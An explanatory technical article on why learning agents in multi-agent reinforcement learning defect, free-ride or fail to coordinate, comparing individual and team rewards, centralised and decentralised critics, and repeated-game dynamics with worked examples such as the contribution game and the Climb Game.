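# Rewards, decentralised critics and group penalties as causes of defection among learning agents

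## How the agents learn, and what counts as defection

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment. Robot fleets and teams in video games are standard examples, and some researchers now treat groups of cooperating language models in the same way.

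Agents that learn together often settle on behaviour that leaves the whole group worse off than cooperation would. Three features of their training are commonly blamed. Each agent may be rewarded only for its own results. Each may have its own critic, a learned estimate of future reward that guides training. Or the designers may impose a group penalty, a deduction applied to every member for a joint result, regardless of who caused it. Whether any of these causes defection depends on how the agents learn and how defection is defined.

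### A task from one agent's side

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple task called cooperative navigation. Agents move about a flat area with several landmarks, and the group's goal is to have an agent near each one. At every step, each agent receives an observation (the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks) and takes an action (a movement in some direction). All the agents move at once, and the environment then returns a reward that is higher the closer they come to covering every landmark, with a deduction for collisions.

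An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each available action. Lowe and colleagues let the policy depend on the latest observation only. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the whole history of the agent's observations and actions instead, since one observation can leave out things that matter for the choice. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from the present step $t$ onwards:

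$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. Lowe and colleagues used 0.95, so a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 0.60. With a factor of 0.99, it would count as about 0.90. This matters for cooperation because helping often lowers an agent's reward now and raises it later. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon. A low discount factor can therefore lead an agent to defect even where cooperating would have earned it more reward in the long run.

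An independent learner learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are also revising their policies, a difficulty that an agent learning alone does not face. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a moving-target problem, in which the best policy for one agent shifts whenever the others change theirs.

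*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) applies this vocabulary beyond robots and grids, to language models that work on a task together. Each model has its own prompt and context, its messages to the others count as actions, and the group has a single reward function.

### Actor-critic learning

Most of the methods discussed here have two learned parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation. Amato describes one round of learning in the basic version as follows.

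1. The agent has some history $h$, and the critic's estimate of the return from here is $V(h)$.
2. The agent draws an action from its policy and receives a reward $r$ and a new observation, which extends the history to $h'$.
3. The training procedure compares what happened with what the critic had predicted, by computing $\delta = r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$.
4. If $\delta$ is positive, the procedure adjusts the actor to make that action likelier in that situation. If $\delta$ is negative, the action becomes less likely. The procedure also moves the critic's estimate $V(h)$ towards $r + \gamma V(h')$.

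Suppose the critic's estimate for the current situation is 5. The agent acts and receives a reward of 1, the estimate for the new situation is 4.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The action was therefore worth $1 + 0.95 \times 4.8 = 5.56$. This is 0.56 more than the critic's first estimate, so the agent becomes more likely to choose that action.

The critic is used only during training, to evaluate the agent's actions. Designers can discard it afterwards, because the agent then acts with the actor alone. "Better than expected" is measured in whatever reward the critic has learned to predict. If that is the agent's own reward, an action that brings the agent slightly more than expected counts as a success even if it greatly harms everyone else.

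### Which reward the critic predicts, and what information it uses

Designers choose both the type of reward and the critic's inputs, and discussions of defection often treat these two choices as one. An individual reward is computed from one agent's own results and given only to that agent. A team reward is one number, computed from the group's results, that every agent receives. A decentralised critic takes in only one agent's own observations and actions, while a centralised critic takes in information from all the agents during training. Either kind of critic can predict either kind of reward, so there are four combinations.

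| | Decentralised critic | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual reward** | Independent DDPG | MADDPG |
| **Team reward** | Independent PPO | COMA |

DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, is an actor-critic method for a single agent. Lowe and colleagues ran it separately for each agent as a baseline, and in their tasks with conflicting goals each copy learned from its own agent's reward. Independent PPO comes from *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). Its critic takes one agent's local observation as input, yet the target it learns to predict comes from the team reward. (Amato points out that standard implementations have all the agents share one network. The input at each use is still one agent's own.)

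*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduces COMA, whose critic predicts the team's return from the global state and all the agents' actions. COMA uses this critic to compare an agent's action with the alternatives open to it. This comparison is a learned form of the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had if one agent's action had been removed or replaced with a default.

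MADDPG, introduced by Lowe and colleagues, is the easiest method to misclassify. Each agent has its own critic, which sounds decentralised, but every critic takes in the observations and actions of all the agents. The agents have separate critics because their rewards are private. Du and colleagues explain that a single critic is enough when all agents receive the same team reward, whereas private rewards call for one critic per agent. Textbook treatments can obscure this connection. Amato covers only tasks with a joint reward, so he presents MADDPG with one shared critic and mentions that the original has separate ones.

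The algorithm works like this. Each agent $i$ acts on its own observation, with some random noise added so that it tries new things. A memory stores every step, including the observations $\mathbf{x}$ of all $N$ agents, all their actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and all their separate rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$. From samples of that memory, agent $i$'s critic $Q_i$ learns to match the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'),$$

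where $\mathbf{x}'$ stands for the next observations and $a_1', \dots, a_N'$ for the actions that the agents' current policies would take there. (In practice slowly updated copies of the policies and the critic supply the right-hand side, for stability.) The actor then moves in the direction in which $Q_i$ rises as agent $i$'s own action changes, with the other agents' actions fixed. The only reward in the target is $r_i$. Information about the others improves the prediction of agent $i$'s reward and does not put their rewards into it.

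Lowe and colleagues gave the critic every agent's actions so that the environment would not appear to change when the other agents change their policies. This makes what the critic has to learn more stable. However, the critic's input grows with the number of agents, and all this information has to be collected during training.

MADDPG could greatly outperform independent DDPG. In one experiment, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the target, and a listener could move but did not know the target. After 25,000 training episodes, listeners reached the target 84.0% of the time with MADDPG and 32.0% with independent DDPG. Listeners trained with the older methods tended to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The speaker and listener had the same goal, so neither could gain at the other's expense, and the poor result with DDPG was a failure to learn, not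 defection.

### The contribution game

A small example makes the terms exact. Four agents each hold one unit and either keep it or contribute it to a pool. The rules double every contribution and split the result equally among all four agents. Each agent's payoff is its gain or loss relative to the unit it began with. An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.5 from its own contribution, a net change of -0.5. The other three receive 0.5 each, so the group gains 1.

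With $k$ contributors, each contributor ends with $0.5k - 1$, each keeper with $0.5k$, and the group's total is $k$.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each keeper | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 4 |

Each agent earns 0.5 more by keeping its unit, whatever the other three do. But if all four keep their units, they gain nothing, when they could have gained 1 each. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

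Economists call this one a public goods game, and it has become a common test for language models. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), if the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium (the outcome from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone), while the group does best when everyone contributes fully. A player's private return on each token it contributes is the multiplier divided by the number of players, here 2/4. Once that ratio exceeds 1, a player gains by contributing and the dilemma disappears, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) notes. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a larger group and a multiplier of 5 but the same private return of 0.5 per token. In the four-player version in *Communication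 Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the multiplier is 1.6 and the return 0.4, so the individual loses slightly more by contributing.

### Telling three failures apart

Suppose an observer finds four trained agents all keeping their units. At least three different things could have gone wrong.

Defection means choosing the action that raises an agent's own reward and lowers the group's total. In the contribution game with individual rewards, an agent defects by keeping the unit.

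Free-riding means contributing little to a team effort while receiving its benefits. When rewards are individual, a free-rider is usually also a defector, and much of the literature uses the words interchangeably. But agents also idle when every agent receives the team reward, even though they gain nothing by idling. This is called the lazy agent problem. Du and colleagues trace it to credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a result. An agent that receives only the group's total reward cannot easily separate its own effect from that of the others.

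Coordination failure means that agents settle on a worse joint outcome even though none would gain by leaving the better one. It can arise in the contribution game if one rule is changed so that the pool pays out only when all four agents contribute, and contributions are otherwise lost. Full contribution still yields 1 each, and no agent gains by abandoning it. But a lone contributor now loses its whole unit, and agents that have seen joint attempts fail may go back to keeping their units.

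Two experiments distinguish the cases. The first starts from full contribution, switches one agent to keeping, and records how that agent's reward changes. The second starts from no contributions, switches one agent to contributing, and again records that agent's reward.

| Failure | One agent stops contributing: its own reward | One agent starts contributing: its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Defection (individual rewards) | rises, 1 to 1.5 | falls, 0 to -0.5 |
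| Free-riding (each agent receives the group total) | falls, 4 to 3 | rises, 0 to 1 |
| Coordination failure (pool pays only if all contribute) | falls, 1 to 0 | falls, 0 to -1 |

The group's total falls in every case when one agent stops contributing, so the total alone cannot settle which failure has occurred.

The literature does not always define social dilemmas this strictly. Du and colleagues require greed (exploiting cooperators beats joining them), fear (mutual defection beats being exploited), or both. The original contribution game has both, since 1.5 is more than 1 and 0 is more than -0.5. The all-or-nothing version has only fear but still meets their definition. It is not a dilemma in the stricter sense used above, because an agent does best to contribute when all the others do. The difference matters in practice because a remedy that makes defection unprofitable will not help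 agents for whom it was already unprofitable.

In a task that runs over many steps, no single action is labelled "contribute". Du and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to sort whole policies into cooperative and defecting ones, fix them, and average the rewards over many simulated runs. Whole policies are necessary because a cooperative agent may contribute nothing at some steps. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, studied groups of people and groups of learning agents in a public goods task called Clean Up. Both kinds of group solved the task by taking turns, and the agents contributed nothing between their turns.

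## When individual rewards make defection pay

### The slope of an agent's own return

An agent that learns the contribution game has no access to the payoff table. It has some probability of contributing, and training moves this probability up or down according to the rewards that follow. Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ contributes. Its expected return from one round is

$$J_i = -p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4).$$

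The first term is the unit the agent gives up, and the second is its quarter of the doubled pool. The slope of this return in the agent's own probability is

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial p_i} = -1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Agent $i$'s slope doesn't depend on the other agents' probabilities, so agent $i$ does better by contributing less often, however often the others contribute. But the four returns add up to $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$, which has a slope of +1 in $p_i$. This is 1.5 higher than the slope of agent $i$'s own return because each of the other three agents receives 0.5 from agent $i$'s contribution, and none of that enters agent $i$'s reward.

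Actor-critic training shifts each agent towards actions that increase its own reward. Suppose all four agents contribute half the time. Each then earns 0.5 on average, and a well-trained critic predicts 0.5. An agent receives an average of 0.25 when it contributes, 0.25 less than predicted, and 0.75 when it keeps its unit, 0.25 more than predicted. Training therefore makes all four agents more likely to keep their units.

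As contributions fall, so do the returns, and the critic's prediction falls with them. When each agent contributes one time in ten, the prediction is 0.1, keeping brings 0.15 and contributing brings -0.35. Keeping still brings more than the critic predicts, although each agent now earns a fifth of what it earned at the start.

Training procedures often subtract the average return and divide by the spread to keep learning stable. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, point out that this rescaling leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged, so independent learners in a prisoner's dilemma still converge to defection.

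### Greed and fear

The slope is the same everywhere in the contribution game because the two motives for defecting, greed and fear, are equally strong there. They are easiest to separate with two players. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. Greed is present when $T > R$, and fear when $P > S$.

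If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the slope of an agent's return in its own probability of cooperating is

$$-\big[\,q\,(T - R) + (1 - q)\,(P - S)\,\big].$$

The formula gives greed more weight when the partner cooperates more often, and fear more weight when the partner defects more often. The table applies it to three standard games, using payoffs from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

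| Game | $R, S, T, P$ | Greed, $T-R$ | Fear, $P-S$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | $-1$ |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | -1 | $1 - 2q$ |
| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | -1 | 1 | $2q - 1$ |

The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the three games in which the slope points towards defection whatever the partner does. In Chicken, an agent gains by cooperating with a partner that usually defects, so two learners tend to end up with one cooperating while the other defects. In the stag hunt, the slope points towards cooperation once the partner cooperates more than half the time. Agents that cooperate often enough at the start learn to cooperate fully from individual rewards alone, while those that cooperate too rarely end up in the coordination failure described earlier.

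One possible remedy is to lower $T$ from 4 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. This removes greed but leaves fear, which gives the same slope as the stag hunt, so two agents that mostly defect would keep defecting.

### What changes when the game repeats

In a repeated game, unlike the single rounds considered so far, an agent's choice now can affect what the others do later. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* repeats a common claim from the literature on autonomous agents that groups have little incentive to cooperate if agents respond to individual rewards. This claim is too strong for repeated games, although it holds for a single round.

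Suppose the four agents play the contribution game indefinitely and can see what everyone did in the previous round. Each follows a rule called grim trigger, under which it contributes as long as everyone contributed last time and otherwise keeps its unit. An agent that abandons full contribution gains 0.5 once, because it receives 1.5 instead of 1. From the next round on, it receives 0 instead of 1. Abandoning cooperation does not pay if

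$$0.5 \le \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds for any discount factor $\gamma$ of at least one third. At the 0.95 used in the earlier examples, the future loss is worth 19 and the immediate gain 0.5. Full contribution is then a Nash equilibrium, even though every agent still receives nothing but its own reward.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that contributes while the others always keep their units only loses money. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium for two players who remember one round, including mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn.

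### Why independent learners tend to miss cooperation

The best-known demonstration is in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), where two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each received -1 for mutual cooperation and -2 for mutual defection; when only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator -3. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, so future rewards counted heavily. Over 50 training runs, ordinary independent learners averaged -1.98 per round, which is almost constant mutual defection.

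An independent learner updates its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. At the start of training, both policies are random, and a random partner hardly reacts to the agent's last move, so defecting is the best reply. Both agents therefore move towards defection, and soon neither has a partner that rewards cooperation. An agent could escape by accounting for how its own policy affects what its partner learns, but the ordinary update has no term for that effect.

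Foerster and colleagues added the missing term. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two agents' policy parameters and $V_1$ for agent 1's expected return. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. Their method, LOLA, changes it to raise

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 would take next to improve its own return. Since that step depends on $\theta_1$, agent 1 can choose a policy that makes cooperation the better thing for agent 2 to learn.

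Pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06 per round, close to full cooperation. Most of the agents had learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The ordinary learners had the same individual rewards, so the rewards alone cannot explain why they defected. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) list two separate reasons for mutual defection: the reward structure, and naive learners' failure to consider how others learn.

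LOLA needs information that an independent learner lacks. The basic version uses the partner's expected return and exact policy parameters. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. However, a LOLA agent still did better than an ordinary learner whether its partner was an ordinary learner or another LOLA agent.

### Independent learners that do cooperate

Some simple learners learn to cooperate without any such addition. A Q-learner keeps a table of values, each estimating the return from taking a particular action in a particular situation and acting well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries another. After each step, it moves that action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

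*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners that remember one round can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using this strategy cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if their choices differed. Without random exploration, learning passes through three stages.

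1. Both players always defect. The only value that changes is the one for defecting after mutual defection, and it sinks towards what endless defection is really worth. The value for cooperating in that situation began higher than this and has not changed, because nobody has tried it. Eventually it is the larger of the two, and both players cooperate.
2. The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The value for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls until it drops below the value for continuing to cooperate.
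3. Both players cooperate after mutual cooperation. What they earn confirms the choice, and they stay there.

The result depends on the starting values. They must be high enough that defection yields less than the players expected, which leads them to try cooperation, but they must also fall within certain limits. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves a value, must be small, and so must the rate of exploration. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, the players never reached cooperation when they explored 20% of the time.

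The discount factor must also be high enough. A player that defects from mutual cooperation gains $T - R$ at once. In the next round both players defect, which costs it $R - P$, and then both return to cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore last only if

$$\gamma > \frac{T - R}{R - P}.$$

With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, the right-hand side is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Altmann and colleagues used the same four payoffs. The proof concerns games where this form of cooperation is stable, so it is not contradicted when independent learners defect in these games. The algorithms also differ, so comparing the studies does not show how much the payoffs contributed. In the four-agent contribution game, the same reasoning gives a discount factor threshold of 0.5.

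The proof has a larger limitation. Both players use and update one shared table, so they change their minds at the same moment. Two truly independent learners need not do so. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each agent its own table and used a close relative of Q-learning called Expected SARSA. They set $R$ to 1 and $P$ to 0, and derived how much patience win-stay, lose-shift requires when each agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$:

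$$\gamma > \frac{2(T-1) + \epsilon\,(1 - S - T)}{2(1-\epsilon)^2}.$$

For $T = 1.5$ and $S = -0.2$, the threshold is 0.5 without exploration, about 0.60 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and about 0.93 when $\epsilon$ is 0.3. Random moves disrupt cooperation, so agents that explore more must give more weight to future rewards for cooperation to survive. Constant defection was stable at every setting.

Barfuss and Meylahn then measured how often learners reach the cooperative strategy. When they averaged out the randomness of learning, at most 40–50% of random starting tables led to it, even with exploration and learning rates below 0.1. When they let the agents learn from limited, noisy samples of experience, the share rose to 80% or more. They suggest that chance fluctuations dislodge learners from defection more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. But cooperation came slowly. Agents that updated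 after every round needed on the order of a million rounds, and agents that updated from batches needed about a tenth as many.

Memory is essential to all these results. Bertrand and colleagues review earlier work on Q-learners that cannot see the previous round. For such learners, no equilibrium exists in which cooperating has the higher value. (At some exploration rates the two values can tie, which produces partial cooperation.)

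Economists have reason to dislike cooperation between competing sellers, because it raises prices. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which sellers pursuing their own profits saw their margins rise after pricing algorithms spread, but only where several competitors used them.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

An agent in a matrix game cooperates or defects by choosing one of two actions, but in a task with space and time it must also learn how to carry out either behaviour. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues built two such tasks on small grids. Two agents played each task, learning independently with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network instead of a table of values. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around it, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

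In Gathering, an agent received 1 for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a set time. Agents could also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice left the game for a while, which let its rival collect apples undisturbed. Firing itself brought no reward, so Leibo and colleagues took frequent firing as a sign of defection. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most where apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time.

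In Wolfpack, two agents hunted a moving prey. When one of them touched it, every agent within a certain radius received a reward, which was larger if both were there. The agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the radius was wider. They cooperated in two ways, either by meeting first and then hunting, or by finding the prey and waiting for the partner.

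To check that these tasks were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues paired policies trained under different conditions and measured the payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ from the rewards. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, where agents had reason to defect out of both greed, because they could take all the apples, and fear, because an aggressive rival could remove them. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and stag hunts, depending on the settings.

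In both tasks, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, defected more, contrary to what one would expect from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues offer a likely explanation for Gathering: chasing a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection brings an immediate reward and later losses. A high discount factor favours whichever behaviour has the delayed reward, whether that is cooperation or defection.

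Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn, since hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A larger memory of past experience reduced defection in both tasks, apparently because it helped agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

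The word "defection" may not fit all of these findings. A wolf that hunts alone may not have learned to coordinate, and where the measured payoffs form a stag hunt, it would gain by joining a partner that cooperates. Gathering is the clearer case because agents learned a difficult skill whose only use was to take apples from a rival. The networks were very small, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the effects of network size may not extend to modern systems.

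Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA on an existing spatial task, the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent each receive 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Ordinary independent learners took every coin they could, which gives both an average reward of zero. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. As in the matrix game, a different learning rule changed the outcome under the same individual rewards. *SocialJax (2025)* is a recent evaluation suite for the type of task that Leibo and colleagues introduced.

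### When individual reward is enough to cause defection

Individual reward is sufficient for defection when two conditions hold together. Defecting must raise an agent's own reward whatever the others are doing, so that both greed and fear are present. And the agent's choice must not affect the others' later behaviour enough to outweigh that gain. If defecting brings an extra $g$ now and the others' responses cost the agent $L_k$ after $k$ rounds, defection pays when

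$$g > \gamma L_1 + \gamma^2 L_2 + \gamma^3 L_3 + \dots$$

The right-hand side is zero in a single round, or among agents that cannot observe or remember what happened. It is also zero among agents that always defect, so learners that have reached mutual defection have no individual incentive to leave it. When agents can respond to one another, individual rewards can lead to defection but do not guarantee it. The result depends on the learning rule, the starting point and the amount of exploration.

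Individual reward does no harm when $g$ is negative, because the agent then loses by defecting. In the contribution game, raising the multiplier from 2 to 5 changes the slope of an agent's own return from -0.5 to +0.25, so each agent learns to contribute for its own benefit. Similarly, in Gathering, when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing a rival gained nothing, and the agents did not learn to attack at any discount factor tested. Du and colleagues note that agents learn more easily from individual rewards than from a single team reward, which is a reason to keep individual rewards in such tasks.

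## What a separate critic for each agent changes

In the contribution game, the incentive to keep rather than contribute comes from the rewards and can be derived without a critic. Separate critics can still look like a cause of defection, because a decentralised critic evaluates an agent's actions from that agent's own observations and so seems bound to miss the harm those actions do to others. Testing this means holding the reward fixed and changing only the information the critic receives.

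### One game, four combinations

Suppose the four agents play a single round, each contributes half the time, and the critics are trained well enough to predict accurately. Agent 1's decentralised critic takes in only agent 1's action, so it learns one value for contributing and one for keeping, each averaged over the other three agents' actions. A centralised critic takes in all four actions and learns a value for every combination.

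| Reward | Critic | Value of contributing | Value of keeping | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Decentralised | 0.25 | 0.75 | -0.5 |
| Individual | Centralised | -0.5 to 1, average 0.25 | 0 to 1.5, average 0.75 | -0.5 |
| Team (group total) | Decentralised | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Team (group total) | Centralised | 1 to 4, average 2.5 | 0 to 3, average 1.5 | 1 |

Centralising the critic spreads out its values but doesn't change the average gain from contributing. A centralised critic that predicts agent 1's own reward has full information about the other three agents, but its prediction is still 0.5 lower when agent 1 contributes, whatever the others do. Replacing the individual reward with the team reward turns this loss of 0.5 into a gain of 1.

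Under the team reward, each agent's reward is the group's total. No action can raise one while lowering the other, so agents cannot defect with either critic. A decentralised critic might still lead them to free-ride or fail to coordinate, so comparing the critics matters for team rewards too.

### Why the two critics agree on average

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) prove that, under a team reward, centralised and decentralised critics give the agents' policies the same update on average. Researchers have often credited centralised critics with making cooperation easier to learn, but Lyu, Xiao and colleagues point out that the leading work had not compared its methods with versions that use decentralised critics.

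In both cases, agent $i$ chooses its action $a_i$ from its own history $h_i$. Write $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ for the histories and actions of all the agents together. The centralised critic estimates $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, the team return to expect after that combination. The decentralised critic estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, the team return to expect given only agent $i$'s part of it. When both are accurate,

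$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

In words, the decentralised value is the centralised value averaged over what the other agents may have observed and may be doing.

The actor's update multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the change in agent $i$'s policy parameters that makes the chosen action likelier. This factor depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. It is therefore the same in all situations that look alike to agent $i$, and one can average the critic's values over those situations first:

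$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the expected update with the centralised critic, and the right-hand side is the expected update with the decentralised one. A decentralised critic averages over the other agents while it learns its values, whereas with a centralised critic the actor does the averaging over many updates.

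The theorem is about team rewards, but the averaging step works for any reward as long as both critics predict the same reward. This is why the two individual-reward rows in the table also match.

The proof assumes that both critics are accurate for the agents' current policies, an assumption Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. The 2021 version also cuts histories off at a fixed length. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter proof under assumptions closer to normal practice. Both versions cover methods that use experience from the current policies to raise or lower the probabilities of actions. MADDPG adjusts its actors differently and learns from stored older experience, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

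The two critics must also work from the agents' histories. Many centralised critics take in the true state of the environment instead, and the 2024 paper proves that a critic using the state alone can push the policies in the wrong direction on average. In a task called Dec-Tiger, for example, two agents can listen for clues before opening one of two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger. Listening does not move the treasure, so a critic that takes in only the treasure's location assigns the same value before and after listening, and the agents get no credit for what they have found out. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories. They add that the problem often does not show up in popular benchmarks because their agents can observe most of what matters.

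*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* describes the same kind of critic for teams of language models. A single critic predicts the team's return from all the models' histories. According to the paper, its estimates are less noisy than raw returns, and it can credit earlier turns for a reward at the end of a task. Both advantages come from having a learned critic at all, so they are not reasons to centralise it.

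### A better outcome that neither critic reaches

Agents can fail to learn the best joint action even when a centralised critic values it correctly. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, an older test in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward listed in the table for that pair of actions.

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
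| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | -30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose A. But if agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1 gets an average of $(11 - 30 + 0)/3$, or about -6.3, from A, about -7.7 from B and about 3.7 from C. Agent 2 faces a similar choice, so both agents learn to prefer C.

A centralised critic soon learns that the joint action (A, A) is worth 11. But agent 1 controls only its own action, so when it chooses A, the critic returns 11, -30 or 0 depending on agent 2's action, and the updates average out to -6.3 again. A becomes agent 1's best action only when agent 2 chooses A more than about 65% of the time, assuming agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between B and C.

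In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic both settled on C, for a reward of 5. According to the table, agent 2 alone could have raised this to 6 by switching to B. A single controller that chose both actions always found the pair worth 11. The centralised critic had the same information as this controller, but two separate actors could not use it.

This is a coordination failure. If both agents played A, neither would gain by switching, but the -30 penalty, which both receive no matter who caused it, keeps them from getting there. Researchers call the better outcome "shadowed" because its value stays hidden from each agent until its partner plays A.

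Move Box is the same problem on a grid. Two agents have to push a heavy box together, either to a near target worth 10 or to a far target worth 100. Agents settled for the near target with either kind of critic. If each agent chose a target only once, and its partner aimed for the far one with probability $q$, it would do better to aim for the far one whenever $100q > 10(1-q)$, which holds for any $q$ above $1/11$. The actual task is harder, presumably because the far target requires a longer series of joint pushes, which rarely happens while the agents are still exploring. If one agent doesn't push towards the far target, the other has to settle for the near one too. Both agents receive the same reward, so each gets 90 less by settling for the near target, though an observer might call the behaviour selfish.

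### Outdated estimates and noisy updates

Centralised and decentralised critics behave differently during training, when neither is ever fully accurate. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents preparing breakfast. Agent 1 brings cereal or pickles, and agent 2 brings milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns the team a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing.

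If agent 2 brings milk half the time, an accurate decentralised critic gives cereal a value of 1.5 whenever agent 1 brings it. A centralised critic gives it a value of 3 when agent 2 brings milk and 0 when agent 2 brings vodka. Agent 1 learns to bring cereal in either case, but with the centralised critic its updates vary with agent 2's choice. Lyu and colleagues prove that, once the critics are accurate, centralising them can increase the variance of the policy updates but never reduce it. In 200 trials of the breakfast game, the variance caused by the partner's choice was zero with decentralised critics and above zero with centralised ones.

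Differences in what the agents observe add further noise. Suppose an agent earns a reward for guessing a random signal that only its partner can see. A decentralised critic values every guess at zero, which is the correct average. A centralised critic receives the signal, so its values vary between high and low, although the guessing agent cannot use that information.

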